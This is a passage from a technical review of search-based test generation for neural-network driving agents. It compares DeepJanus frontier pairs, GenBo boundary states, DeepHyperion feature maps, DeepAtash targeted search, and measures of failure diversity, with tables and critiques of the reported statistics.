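| Both roads fail | −0.5 m | −0.8 m | 0.40 |

While the car passes on both roads, making either one harder lowers f₂. As soon as the car fails on just one of them, f₂ drops to −1, its lowest value. If the car fails on both, the product becomes positive again and the pair scores worse. A search that only minimised the lane margin would select the pair in the last row of the table, but minimising f₂ moves the search back towards the boundary between passing and failing.

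All pairs with one pass and one failure score −1, however far apart their margins are. Margins of 1.9 and −3 metres count the same as 0.1 and −0.1. The first function, f₁, is therefore needed to keep the two roads similar. It also rewards pairs that differ from those already found, and the search maximises it:

f₁ = distance to the nearest archived pair − k · distance between the pair's two roads

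DeepJanus compares two pairs by matching their roads in both possible ways and taking the smaller average distance. In the road experiment, k was 0.01, so ten units of distance within a pair offset only a tenth of a unit of novelty. Therefore, f₁ depends mainly on novelty, and the similarity of the two roads in a pair depends more on small mutations and the archive's rules.

### Road distance and the archive

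Both terms of f₁ require a distance between roads, and DeepJanus uses a weighted Levenshtein distance. Levenshtein distance, originally a measure for text, is the minimum number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. Weighting makes some edits count more than others. *Does Road Diversity Really Matter in Testing Automated Driving Systems?* (Klikovits, Cetinkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes the sequence for a road as the angles between consecutive short segments.

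Suppose that inserting or deleting an angle adds 5 to the distance between two roads, and replacing one adds the difference in degrees. These values are invented. One road turns by 0, 10, 20 and 0 degrees, and another by 0, 0, 10 and 20. Comparing them position by position gives a difference of 40. The smallest total is 10, from inserting a zero at the start of the first road and deleting the one at its end. The distance is small because the second road has the same bend one segment later. Rotating a whole road on the map doesn't change its turning angles, so it doesn't make the road count as new.

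Klikovits and colleagues point out that published studies report which road distance they used but never justify the choice. They also knew of no study that had tested the assumption behind these distances, that more varied road shapes lead to more varied driving. They planned to compare 47 diversity measures on more than 97,000 simulated roads. Until such a comparison supports the Levenshtein distance, a frontier that is well spread by this measure may still contain many versions of the same driving error.

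DeepJanus stores the frontier pairs in an archive, which it returns as the final result. A new pair enters if its distance from the nearest archived pair exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, DeepJanus keeps whichever of those two pairs has roads more similar to each other. A lower threshold gives a more detailed frontier with more pairs, so one can infer little about an agent from the number of pairs alone.

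Riccio and Tonella set the threshold for roads to 35. Frontier roads in their experiment averaged about 56 units from a straight road, so 35 is a large distance, and each run sampled the frontier only coarsely.

The search can still get stuck around a few seeds. Repopulation removes pairs whose seed already has a descendant in the archive and adds new pairs from seeds that have none. Repopulation stops once every seed has produced a frontier pair.

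### An experiment with two steering networks

Riccio and Tonella trained two DAVE-2 models on images and steering angles from the BeamNG autopilot. For the worse model, the autopilot drove at up to 15 mph (24 km/h) on a single road shaped like a sine wave. For the better one, it drove 30 varied roads. All other training settings were the same. They then ran DeepJanus ten times on each model.

They judged whether a failing road was valid by the AASHTO minimum bend radius for 15 mph, which is 14.3 metres. A failing road with a tighter bend counted as outside the range the model had to handle. They also calculated the frontier radius, the average Levenshtein distance of the frontier roads from a straight road. They calculated an inner radius from the roads the car drove correctly and an outer radius from those on which it failed.

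| | Better model | Worse model |
|---|---|---|
| Failing roads on the frontier | 142 | 229 |
| Valid by the AASHTO rule | 1 (0.7%) | 56 (24%) |
| Average radius of the tightest bend | 11.4 m | 13.0 m |
| Inner frontier radius | 56.0 | 52.9 |
| Outer frontier radius | 57.2 | 55.6 |

The better model's only valid failure was on a road that exceeded the minimum by 11 centimetres. The worse model's 56 valid failures show a real weakness, because a car should be able to follow those roads at 15 mph.

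Workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk also compared the two frontiers. In each comparison, two workers saw the same pair of roads, one from each frontier, and chose the one that looked easier to drive. Both chose the worse model's road in 79 of 100 comparisons and the better model's in 9, and they disagreed in the other 12. The survey design allows for only 90 real comparisons plus ten attention checks with an obvious answer, so the total of 100 probably includes the checks. Even if all ten were among the 79, the result would still be 69 to 9.

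### Does the frontier measure quality?

The experiment shows a difference between the two models, but the evidence for a difference in frontier radius is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. According to the summary, the radius is "significantly larger" for the better system. For driving, this holds only for the inner radius, with a reported p-value of 0.018. The means and spreads in the paper imply a p-value of about 0.002, so the printed value may be a misprint. The outer radius differed by only 3%, with a p-value of 0.093, above the usual limit of 0.05. The ten runs therefore don't establish a difference in outer radius, though they may be too few to detect one that small.

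The Levenshtein distance may be part of the reason. Turning a winding road into a straight one requires edits to every bend, so the radius reflects how much the road turns over its whole length, whereas the car may fail at a single sharp bend. A road with many gentle bends can therefore be as far from a straight road as one with a single hairpin. Riccio and Tonella reached the same conclusions with other reference roads, but changing the reference doesn't remove this problem.

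An average can also hide the failures that matter most. If one agent's frontier roads lie at distances of 50 and 60 and another's at 20 and 90, both have a radius of 55, even though the second agent fails on a much simpler road.

The models differ far more in validity than in radius, but the difference in validity depends on a single threshold, the AASHTO minimum radius. Three quarters of the worse model's frontier roads also broke the AASHTO rule, and its valid roads exceeded the minimum by only 0.7 metres on average. If the bend radii were roughly normally distributed, Frenilla's limit of 10 metres would make about 86% of the better model's failing roads valid, and about 97% of the worse model's. The worse model would still have the gentler frontier, but the better one would no longer appear to fail almost exclusively on unrealistic roads.

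AASHTO sets its minimum radius for comfort, so a car can take tighter bends. At 15 mph, a bend with a radius of 11.4 metres needs a friction coefficient of about 0.40, less than half of what dry tyres provide. The sine-wave road in the training data, y = 10 · sin(x/10), has bends with radii as small as 10 metres, so the autopilot had to drive bends that the rule would exclude. The worse model learned from those bends and still failed on gentler ones, so lack of variety in its training is a more likely cause than lack of sharp bends.

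The paper's other experiment, on handwritten digits, had people judge validity. They correctly read 82 of 90 misclassified digits from the frontier of a poor classifier with 84% accuracy. They also correctly read 69 of 90 from the frontier of a classifier with 99% accuracy, so most failures on the good classifier's frontier were valid. The almost clean result for the better driving model may be partly due to the driving experiment's stricter and simpler validity test.

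Finally, the two driving models differ greatly, with one trained on a single road and the other on thirty. A measure that separates them may not help a developer choose between two good candidates. The search also can't prove that an agent has no valid failures, since it may have missed them.

### What a frontier adds to a failure rate

A failure rate depends heavily on which roads the tester chooses. Suppose two agents each fail on 30 of 300 generated roads, but one starts to fail when the bend radius drops below 12 metres and the other when it drops below 25 metres. Their failure rates are equal, but the second agent has the more serious problem. Frontier pairs show this difference. An engineer can also look at the roads in each pair and judge whether a real car might meet them, though not how often.

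A pair also helps to explain a failure. The two roads share most of their shape, so the cause is probably in the part that differs. With only a single failing road that has five bends, an engineer has to work out from the log which bend caused the failure and how much easier it would have to be for the system to pass. Some pairs will be misleading, because the outcome on a road near the boundary between passing and failing can change by chance.

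Riccio and Tonella also compared DeepJanus with DLFuzz, a tool that alters pixels. They used digit classifiers because DLFuzz can't test driving. The radius DeepJanus found was significantly larger for the better classifier than for the poorer one (10.60 against 10.33). With DLFuzz, the radii were 9.89 and 9.98, and the difference was not significant, possibly because DLFuzz makes small changes and stays near its starting image, whatever the classifier's quality. DeepJanus moves the strokes of the digit and searches for varied results, so it explores much more of the region where the classifier begins to fail.

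### Boundary states on a fixed track

*Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) introduces GenBo, a tool that finds the edge of failure without generating any roads. GenBo keeps the track fixed and changes the car's starting state, which consists of its position, direction and speed. It looks for boundary state pairs, which are two similar states where the car stays in its lane from one and leaves it from the other. In one example, the car started from the same position and in the same direction both times, but it stayed in its lane when it started at about 24 km/h and left it when it started at about 27 km/h.

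The experiment used DAVE-2 in Donkey Car, an open-source simulator. A state was valid if the car's centre was inside the lane, its speed was at most 30 km/h and it pointed within 20 degrees of the road's direction. Two states counted as similar if they differed by at most 0.4 metres, 3 km/h and 7.2 degrees. The car passed if it stayed in its lane for 12.5 seconds.

GenBo searches in four steps:

1. Take a state from a drive by an autopilot and create a similar second state. Continue only if the agent passes from both.
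2. Mutate the pair several times in a row. Each mutation moves the car further from the lane centre, makes it faster or turns it further from the road's direction.
3. Drive from the last pair. If the agent fails from both states, try a pair in the middle of the sequence.
4. Continue with the harder half if both drives pass, or the easier half if both fail, until one drive passes and the other fails.

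This binary search would need about ten checks for a sequence of 1,000 pairs. Biagiola and Tonella used sequences of three, where the saving is small. The method assumes that difficulty rises along the sequence. Biagiola and Tonella tested this and found that the car's greatest distance from the lane centre tended to increase with further mutations.

They compared the autopilot and four versions of DAVE-2 (M1 to M4) saved at different points in the same training run. M1 had the highest validation error and M4 the lowest. The frontier radius here is the distance of the failing start states from an ideal state, in which the car is stationary in the lane centre and points along the road. A value of 1 corresponds to the most extreme valid state. Recoverability is the share of drives in which an agent keeps its lane when it starts from other agents' boundary states.

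| Agent | Pairs found per run | Radius | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 10.7 | 0.63 | 16% |
| M2 | 7.8 | 0.72 | 55% |
| M3 | 4.8 | 0.75 | 72% |
| M4 | 5.9 | 0.73 | 70% |
| Autopilot | 1.3 | 0.75 | 99% |

All four networks could drive two laps of this track from a normal start without leaving the lane, so an ordinary test there would have given each a failure rate of zero. Their boundary states, however, differ greatly. This is better evidence for the value of a frontier than DeepJanus's comparison of two very unequal models.

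The same results weaken the case for the radius. It separates M1 from the others but hardly changes after M2, and it is the same for M3 as for the autopilot. Because the radius averages only over the failures that the search found, an agent that fails in very few states can have the same radius as one that fails in many.

Recoverability works better because it tests one agent on states that another found difficult. M2 kept its lane in 99% of drives from the states that M1 had barely managed, while M1 did so in only 30% of drives from the states that M2 had barely managed. The averages in the table exaggerate some differences because no agent is tested on its own states, so each average covers a different set of tests. All four networks were tested on the autopilot's boundary states, though. M1 to M4 recovered in 0%, 4%, 29% and 32% of drives from the states the autopilot had managed, and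 in 0%, 0%, 18% and 4% of drives from those on which it had failed. It remains unclear whether M3 or M4 is better, and the autopilot had only about 12 pairs in nine runs.

A start state may meet the three conditions even though the car would never reach it by itself. For example, a network that always slows down before a bend would not normally enter it at 30 km/h. GenBo therefore measures how well an agent recovers from a disturbance, while DeepJanus measures which roads the agent can drive from a normal start.

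### Separating hard tests from impossible ones

Newer work on image classifiers targets a particular boundary rather than any failure. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) presents Mimicry, which starts from an image and takes the classifier's second most probable class as its target. It then mixes features of the original image with those of an image from the target class. On five classifiers, it found inputs up to 25 times closer to the theoretical decision boundary than two earlier methods did. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) likewise defines boundary inputs as those with balanced class confidences.

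A steering network outputs an angle rather than class probabilities, so the method can't be applied directly. DeepJanus uses the lane margin for a similar purpose, but measuring it requires a full drive.

*ScenePilot*, a 2026 paper on traffic scenarios, addresses the weak test of validity. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, distinguish what a particular driving agent can handle from what is physically possible. They target the "boundary band" between the two, where a collision is avoidable but the agent still fails. Their method controls the surrounding vehicles and maximises the predicted risk to the agent under a limit on physical difficulty:

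maximise total risk, subject to total feasibility ≥ ε

The feasibility score combines stopping distances with the room to swerve before a collision. It becomes negative when neither braking nor steering could prevent the crash. Changing ε moves the search closer to the physical limit or further from it. Because the condition applies to a total over the whole scenario, a scenario could meet it even if the crash were unavoidable at a few moments. Ruan and colleagues therefore add a check at each step.

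The same distinction would improve the road experiments. A tester could calculate whether any steering and speed would keep the car in its lane on a given road, and separately check whether an engineer would build that road. The bend radius in DeepJanus is only a rough indication of whether an engineer would build the road, and it doesn't show whether a car could stay in its lane there.

### Locating the edge with repeated drives

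A frontier pair treats failure as a sharp edge, but near the edge the same test may sometimes pass and sometimes fail. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, define the boundary as the point where the probability of passing is one half. They vary one measured factor, such as the width of a gap between parked cars, and drive each version several times. Where outcomes are mixed, they fit a logistic curve:

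probability of passing = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (x − x*)))

Here x is the measured factor, x* is the boundary and β is the steepness of the change. The method then resamples the drives to calculate an interval for x*. It produces two curves for each agent, one for whether it attempts the gap and one for whether it gets through without contact.

They tested seven agents in CARLA. In one set of tests, two parked cars left a gap that ranged from 3.64 metres down to zero. The network TFv6 passed cleanly when the gap was at least 2.84 metres and stopped rather than attempt gaps below 2.82 metres. SimLingo passed cleanly only from 3.38 metres but attempted every gap, even when the cars closed the road completely.

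The agents' ranking changed with the obstacle. SimLingo needed a wider gap than any other agent between parked cars, but it got through the narrowest gap, 2.44 metres, between street barriers and a vending machine. Among the camera and sensor agents, HiP-AD did best with the parked cars and worst with the barriers. Averaging over different kinds of boundary, as the frontier radius does, would hide these reversals.

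Two other results are relevant to the assumptions behind DeepJanus and GenBo. When a vending machine and two bins stood at the roadside, TFv6 refused to pass in 20 of 36 drives, including some in which nothing blocked its lane. It passed cleanly in every drive only at the deepest intrusion. Difficulty did not rise steadily with intrusion depth, so a binary search could have missed part of the boundary. In other tests, a rule-based expert hit a vending machine in all 36 drives, although the road was always wide enough to pass. Letting an expert driver decide which tests are possible would have excluded all of these valid tests.

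Bulat and colleagues studied obstacles and traffic, not curved roads, but a tester could vary the radius of a bend in the same way. Testing twelve radii with three drives each would take 36 drives per agent, compared with about 1,200 candidate pairs in one DeepJanus run. The smaller experiment would give a good measurement of one boundary between passing and failing, and of its uncertainty. It would not cover roads that combine bends in ways the tester hadn't thought of, and a search over whole road shapes is worth the extra simulation for finding failures there.

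## Mapping failures by road shape and driving behaviour

A feature map sorts tests by measured properties, so it can show what failing roads have in common, whereas a frontier pair shows only two roads, one on each side of failure. If one axis is the number of turns and the other is the radius of the sharpest bend, each cell holds roads with similar values of both. When the failures fall in one corner of the map, an engineer can describe them, for example, as roads with many turns and at least one hairpin.

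### How DeepHyperion fills a map

Filling such a map requires a search that doesn't settle on one kind of road. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes MAP-Elites, an algorithm that looks for the best candidate in every cell instead of the best one overall. In their example, it finds the fastest robot for each combination of height and weight. Mouret and Clune call this illumination because the result shows how performance varies across the map.

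*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues, 2021) applied the algorithm to a steering network. The paper's tool, also called DeepHyperion, treats the road with the smallest lane margin as the best in its cell. Each filled cell therefore ends up with a failing road or the road closest to failure that the search found there.

The tool drives 40 random valid roads and keeps 24 that lie far apart on the map. It then repeats four steps until the time runs out:

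1. Pick a filled cell at random and copy its road.
2. Mutate the copy by moving its control points, as DeepJanus does.
3. Let the car drive the new road, and measure the smallest lane margin and the features.
4. Find the cell that matches those features. Keep the new road if the cell is empty or if its current road has a larger margin. Otherwise, discard the new road.

The table shows the steps of a short search, using invented values. The map has one column for each number of turns and one row for each ten-metre range of minimum radius.

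| Road | Copied from | Turns | Minimum radius | Smallest lane margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (random) | 3 | 42 m | 1.2 m | fills an empty cell |
| Q | (random) | 5 | 28 m | 0.6 m | fills an empty cell |
| R | P | 3 | 44 m | 0.9 m | replaces P |
| S | Q | 5 | 22 m | 0.8 m | discarded, because Q is harder |
| T | R | 4 | 36 m | 1.5 m | fills an empty cell |
| U | T | 4 | 33 m | −0.2 m | replaces T |

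T is the easiest of the six roads, but it is kept because it is the only road in its cell, and mutating it produces the first failure. A search that kept only the hardest roads would have dropped T. Mouret and Clune give this kind of indirect path to a solution as one reason why their algorithm can do better than a separate search for each cell.

Unlike the competition software, DeepHyperion does not limit how sharp a bend can be. Some failures on the maps may therefore come from bends tighter than the AASHTO minimum that Riccio and Tonella applied.

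### Choosing the axes

Zohdinasab and colleagues chose the axes for road shape in two stages. First, the four authors examined 40 random roads, with two people rating each road, and named the properties that seemed important. They settled on smoothness (how gentle the turns are), complexity (how many turns there are) and orientation (how many compass directions the road covers), each rated from 0 to 5. The two ratings differed by at most one point for 88 to 96% of the roads, depending on the property. Random ratings would be that close a little under half the time. In the second stage, each author labelled another 100 roads, for a total of 400.

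In the second stage, they calculated several candidate measures for all 440 roads and kept the ones that correlated best with the labels.

| Property | Measure | Correlation with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | Minimum radius: the radius of the smallest circle through three consecutive road points | 0.58 |
| Complexity | Turn count: the number of direction changes of more than 5 degrees between consecutive segments | 0.63 |
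| Orientation | Direction coverage: the number of 10-degree sectors, out of 36, in which the road's segments point | 0.66 |

These correlations are moderate. The measures account for only 34 to 44% of the variation in the labels (the squared correlations), so a map by minimum radius only roughly reflects what people see as smoothness. The procedure can still rule out a poor measure. In a parallel experiment on handwritten digits, the team dropped smoothness because its best measure had a correlation of 0.05. The labels also came from the people who built the tool, and other engineers might have picked other properties.

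Two more axes describe the drive instead of the road. The team took them from Jahangirova and colleagues' work on driving quality, without doing a round of labelling. Steering-angle deviation, the standard deviation of the steering angles during a drive, is high when the car weaves, but also when the road requires a lot of steering.

Mean lateral position describes where in the lane the car drives on average. Zohdinasab and colleagues define it as the mean distance from the lane centre, yet they read low values as driving close to the edge. *Focused Test Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, 2024) defines it as the mean distance from the lane's edge, which fits the maps better. The values on the maps range from 140 to 199, which is consistent with an average distance from the edge in centimetres in a lane about four metres wide. A value of 199 would then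 mean that the car stayed almost exactly in the centre, and 140 that it was 60 centimetres off centre on average.

The team later replaced minimum radius with its reciprocal, maximum curvature, because smooth roads took up too much of the radius axis even though they rarely cause trouble. Bends with radii between 10 and 20 metres take up a tenth of an axis that runs from 10 to 110 metres, but 55% of the corresponding curvature axis.

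### Failures found in ten hours

Zohdinasab and colleagues tested a DAVE-2 model trained much like Riccio and Tonella's better one. They ran DeepHyperion ten times on each of five pairs of axes, with each run lasting ten hours. None of the pairs included direction coverage. They gave DeepJanus the same time and number of runs.

| Tool and axes | Failing roads per run |
|---|---|
| DeepHyperion, turn count and steering deviation | 139.8 |
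| DeepHyperion, turn count and minimum radius | 142.9 |
| DeepHyperion, lateral position and minimum radius | 161.3 |
| DeepHyperion, lateral position and steering deviation | 183.0 |
| DeepHyperion, lateral position and turn count | 213.0 |
| DeepJanus | 5.2 |

DeepHyperion's totals varied widely from run to run, with standard deviations between 43 and 88.

The team also counted mapped misbehaviours, meaning cells with at least one failure, on maps with up to 25 cells along each axis. The map with the two behavioural axes had the highest average, with failures in 53.4 of the 111.8 cells that the search filled. These cells held about 3.4 failing roads each. DeepJanus found about five failing cells on the same map. DeepHyperion's lowest average for any pair of axes was 10.5. Maps with turn count as an axis have fewer cells to fill because the roads had only about nine different numbers of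 turns.

### Whether the comparison with DeepJanus is fair

DeepHyperion's totals include every failing road it tested, even near-copies of earlier failures. DeepJanus's total covers only the distinct pairs in its final archive, so it leaves out failing roads that were tested and then discarded.

Counting cells instead of roads removes many near-copies, but the comparison still favours DeepHyperion because it searches along the same axes used for scoring. DeepJanus instead spreads its pairs out by Levenshtein distance.

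In a follow-up study, *Efficient and Effective Feature Space Exploration for Testing Deep Learning Systems*, Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues (2021) dealt with part of this problem by mapping every road that DeepJanus had driven, including the discarded ones. They compared the result with DeepHyperion-CS, an improved version of their tool. On two of three pairs of axes, the number of failing cells no longer differed significantly. DeepHyperion-CS still had more failing cells on the map of lateral position and turn count, and it filled more cells in total on all three maps.

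Ten to twenty runs are too few to prove that two tools are equally good at finding failures, but much of the 27- to 41-fold gap in the first study must come from differences in what each tool saves. Someone who wants a short list of distinct failures to inspect may prefer DeepJanus's archive. The better-supported advantage of illumination search is that it covers more of the map, including the parts where the car drives well.

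AsFault found almost no failures in the follow-up. The team had to cut AsFault's long roads into pieces to place them on the map, and suggests that the tool is better suited to higher speeds and longer roads.

### The probability of failure in a cell

A failing cell may hold one failure among many successful drives. Zohdinasab and colleagues therefore also calculate the share of tests in each cell that failed. That share is unreliable when a cell has few tests, so they add a Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions. For a failure share p among n tests, its lower bound is:

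lower bound = (p + z²/2n − z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

At the usual 95% level, z is 1.96. A cell counts as high-risk if p is above 0.8 and the lower bound is above 0.65.

If every test in the cell fails, p is 1 and the formula simplifies to n / (n + 3.84). The lower bound is then only 0.44 for three tests, 0.646 for seven, which is just too low, and 0.676 for eight. Such a cell therefore needs at least eight tests to qualify. A cell with one successful drive needs 13 tests, and a cell with two needs 17.

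A single run can rarely supply that many for most cells. If a drive takes 34 seconds, as in Riccio and Tonella's set-up, ten hours allow at most about 1,000 drives, or nine for each of the 112 filled cells. The team therefore combined several runs, which requires common axis limits. *Two is Better Than One*, which later used DeepHyperion, sets these limits to the smallest and largest values in all runs.

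According to the follow-up study, the team calculated the share of failed tests in each cell separately for each run and then averaged these shares across runs. A run with one test in a cell therefore counts as much as a run with ten. If one run has one failure in one test and another has two in ten, the average is 60%, although only 3 of the 11 tests (27%) failed.

Wilson's formula assumes independent tests, but many roads in a cell descend from the same parent, so eight failures may all happen on nearly the same bend. Because the search breeds new roads from the hardest road in each cell, the failure share probably overstates how often the agent would fail on an ordinary road with the same features.

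### Which regions qualified

The high-risk region on the map of lateral position and steering deviation contained drives in which the car kept close to the lane's edge and its steering varied a lot. On the map of lateral position and minimum radius, the region contained drives close to the edge on roads with a very sharp bend. The map of turn count and minimum radius, which uses only the shape of the road, had no high-risk region. Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that behavioural features may therefore be more useful for describing the conditions that lead to failure.

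A less interesting explanation is that mean lateral position partly measures the failure itself. The verdict depends on the smallest lane margin, and mean lateral position appears to be the average of the same margin. Suppose a car stays 0.2 metres from the lane centre for 31 seconds, then 2.5 metres away for three seconds. Those three seconds double its average distance to 0.4 metres and move the test towards the risky end of the axis. A region of failures could appear there even if the roads had nothing in common. Steering deviation may have a milder form of this problem, since a car leaving its lane may steer hard to get back.

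A behavioural map can still separate kinds of failure, such as weaving along the whole road and running wide in one bend. But an engineer can place a road on the map only after the car has driven it, whereas turn count and radius are known before the drive.

The map of turn count and radius has no high-risk region, either because its cells had too few tests or because the outcome also depended on something else, such as the length of the straight before the sharpest bend. In 2024, however, Zohdinasab and colleagues found cells with a failure share above 0.8 on a map of turn count and maximum curvature, although they used a different DAVE-2 model and didn't apply the requirement for the lower bound.

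### Favouring productive parents

DeepHyperion picks each parent road at random. DeepHyperion-CS favours parents whose earlier mutations earned a place on the map, either by filling an empty cell or by replacing an easier road. Each road has a contribution score:

contribution score = successful mutations / times selected

A road that the search has not yet selected has a score of 1. If its first mutation succeeds and its second fails, the score falls to 0.5. In the experiments, the tool picked a parent road uniformly at random half of the time. The other half, it ranked the roads by score and made the top one three times as likely to be chosen as the bottom one. Overall, the top road was only about 1.7 times as likely to be chosen as the bottom one.

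The tool also treats all failures as equally bad by capping the fitness at −0.1. Once a cell contains a failure, a more extreme one can't replace it, and the parent gets no credit for producing it.

In the road experiments, DeepHyperion-CS found significantly more failing cells than DeepHyperion on two of three pairs of axes, and filled significantly more cells on one. The largest efficiency gain, 65%, came from the experiment on digits. The road results are weaker than they look because the researchers ran each comparison ten to twenty times and stopped as soon as the difference became significant. Repeated checking raises the chance of a false positive above the nominal 5%.

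Evidence from other fields is mixed. *From Admission to Retention* (Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues, 2026) tested parent selection on a simulated robot arm and two walking robots, using an archive without fixed cells. On one of the walking robots, a moderate preference for parents with high fitness did no better than random choice. A strong preference reduced the combined score for quality and coverage by 44 to 64%, because the search lost diversity.

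Unlike fitness, the contribution score uses the success of a parent's earlier offspring. Calamita and colleagues found that this success helps predict whether the parent's next offspring will enter the archive. Their better measure of it ranked a parent whose next offspring entered the archive above one whose next offspring didn't 60 to 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They didn't test whether selecting parents by this measure improves the search.

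### Searching for one chosen cell

After looking at a map, an engineer may want more failures from one cell, for instance because cars on the road have started to encounter that combination of features. DeepAtash searches for failures in a cell that the user chooses. Zohdinasab (2024), in *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems*, describes how the original tool did this for classifiers of handwritten digits and film reviews, which take very little compute to test.

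The driving version, DeepAtash-LR, uses NSGA-II with three objectives: bring a road closer to the target cell, reduce the smallest lane margin, and keep the road different from those already in the archive. It first simulates drives on a set of roads to collect data, then trains three linear regressions to predict the two behavioural features and the smallest lane margin from a road's shape. It then simulates only the roads predicted to land in the target cell or right next to it.

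Zohdinasab and colleagues chose three kinds of target cell from DeepHyperion-CS's maps. "Dark" cells had a failure share above 0.8, "grey" cells had a lower share, and "white" cells were empty but next to a filled one. They ran each tool ten times for ten hours. The table shows the average number of failures in the target cell itself. DeepAtash-LR's archive could hold at most ten roads there.

| Target | Axes | DeepAtash-LR | DeepHyperion-CS |
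|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | Curvature, lateral position | 5.3 | 0.1 |
| Dark | Curvature, turn count | 6.4 | 0.1 |
| Grey | Curvature, lateral position | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Grey | Curvature, turn count | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Grey | Turn count, steering deviation | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| White | Curvature, lateral position | 4.7 | 0 |
| White | Curvature, turn count | 7.2 | 0 |
| White | Turn count, steering deviation | 0 | 0 |

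DeepAtash-LR averages about 3.8 and DeepHyperion-CS about 0.06. (The paper prints 3.62 for DeepAtash-LR in this comparison, but its rows average 3.82.) Most of the sixty-fold difference comes from the set-up. DeepHyperion-CS spread its ten hours over the whole map, while DeepAtash-LR spent ten hours on one cell. The team also deliberately chose targets where DeepHyperion-CS had produced few roads or none.

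A comparison with plain DeepAtash, which drives every candidate, isolates the effect of the regressions better. On three of these targets, plain DeepAtash found no failures in or next to the cell in any of its 60 runs. With the regressions and the same search algorithm, the tool completed 1.4 to 2.5 times as many rounds and averaged 1.7 to 6.4 failures in the target cell. But even DeepHyperion-CS, which wasn't targeting these cells, averaged 0.4 to 1.5 failures in or next to them, so plain DeepAtash may have been a weak baseline and the regressions' real benefit may be smaller.

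### Empty cells and hidden properties

According to Mouret and Clune, a cell can stay empty because no candidate has those features or because the search failed to find one that does. This difference matters on DeepHyperion's maps, where the search filled about 112 of up to 625 cells on the behavioural axes. An engineer who assumed the empty cells were safe would be trusting the agent on most of the map without any tests.

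Some cells are empty because no road could fill them. For example, a road without turns can't contain a hairpin. A focused search can show that other cells were only unexplored, as DeepAtash-LR did by finding failures in two of the three white targets. Near the third, it found two failures per run in neighbouring cells but none in the target itself, which may be impossible or only harder to reach. On a behavioural axis, whether a cell can be filled also depends on the driving agent. A network that never weaves will leave some cells with high steering deviation empty on any road, so those empty cells are a sign of good driving.

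A map with two axes also groups together roads that differ in other ways. Suppose two roads each have four turns and a minimum radius of 20 metres, but one has its sharpest bend after a long straight and the other has it near the start, where the car is still moving slowly. Both fall in the same cell. If the agent fails on 50% of the roads in that cell, it could be unreliable on all of them, or it could always fail on one kind and never on the other.

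A third axis could separate them, but with 25 steps on each axis, the map would have 15,625 cells for about 1,000 drives. Zohdinasab and colleagues acknowledge that DeepHyperion may miss failures that don't correspond to the chosen features.

Some newer tools don't need people to choose the axes. Zohdinasab's thesis presents DeepTheia, which takes its features from a neural network, but evaluates it only on image classifiers. *DreamTest* (2026) groups tests into clusters of similar behaviour, but the tester must still choose the number of clusters. In the Donkey Car simulator, several rival tools covered more clusters than DreamTest when there were few, but DreamTest covered more when there were many.

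Features that people can understand do not always give them a useful explanation. Zohdinasab collected 48 questionnaires from software engineers, comparing feature maps with two other methods of explaining failures in two classification tasks. In 28% of cases, the engineers found none of the explanations useful.

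## Counting distinct failures

Researchers usually want a single number for comparing test generators. The simplest is the number of failing roads, but near-copies of the same road each add to the count. A generator that produces 100 failing near-copies of one hairpin therefore scores ten times higher than one that finds ten failures on ten kinds of bend, even though it gives an engineer only one problem to solve.

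In the 2022 tool competition, WOGAN found the most failures of BeamNG.AI, but Gambi and colleagues report that many of them had similar features. In the 2024 competition, OptAngle found more than three times as many failures of BeamNG.AI as either of its rivals, but its failures were the least varied. Raw counts are even less informative if a search starts from known failures because, as *DreamTest* points out, it may generate the same ones again.

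The competition organisers tried three remedies between 2021 and 2024: distances between failures, cells of a feature map, and clusters.

### Distance to the farthest failure

In 2021, Panichella and colleagues measured sparseness. For each failure, they took the distance to the failure farthest from it, and then averaged these distances:

sparseness = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxⱼ dist(i, j)

Here n is the number of failures, and dist is the Levenshtein distance that DeepJanus also uses. If a tool has found two failures 100 units apart, the sparseness is 100. If it then finds a third, different failure halfway between them, the distances from each failure to the one farthest from it are 100, 100 and 50. The sparseness drops to 83, even though the tool has found something new.

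The table compares three invented sets of 100 failures, placed along a line from 0 to 100. It also shows two other simple measures, the average distance between all pairs of failures and the average distance from each failure to its nearest neighbor.

| 100 failures | Sparseness | Average over all pairs | Average to the nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 0 to 100 | 75.3 | 34.0 | 1.01 |
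| 50 copies at 0 and 50 at 100 | 100 | 50.5 | 0 |
| 99 copies at 0 and one failure at 100 | 100 | 2.0 | 1.00 |

Two piles of copies get a higher sparseness than 100 different failures. Real roads can differ in more ways than points on a line, so 100 roads could all be 100 units from each other, but their sparseness would then only equal that of the two piles. In the last row, a single outlier gives 99 copies the maximum score. Each of the other two measures fixes one of these problems but has the other.

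Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, show that this problem is general. For sets of equal size, they require a diversity measure to rise whenever any distance between objects rises, fall when a copy replaces a unique object, and change continuously. Sparseness, which they study as a sum instead of an average, meets only the third requirement. None of the 14 existing measures they examine meets all three. They construct two that do, but computing either is NP-hard, so the time needed can grow very quickly with set size. They suggest that these measures may still be usable for about 100 objects. No tool in the 2023 competition averaged more than 44 failures per run, so a better measure than sparseness may be practical there.

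### Covered cells of a feature map

In 2022, Gambi and colleagues replaced sparseness with a feature map. Its axes were direction coverage and steering-angle deviation, each divided into ten intervals, which gave 100 cells. A year later, Biagiola and colleagues added maximum curvature and mean lateral position. Four features with ten intervals each make 10,000 cells. Their score for one run of a tool is:

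relative OOB coverage = cells with a failure in this run / cells with a failure in any run of any tool

Duplicate failures in the same cell count once, and a new failure never lowers the number of covered cells. The denominator excludes cells that no tool reached, many of which may be impossible to fill, but this exclusion makes each tool's score depend on the other tools' results.

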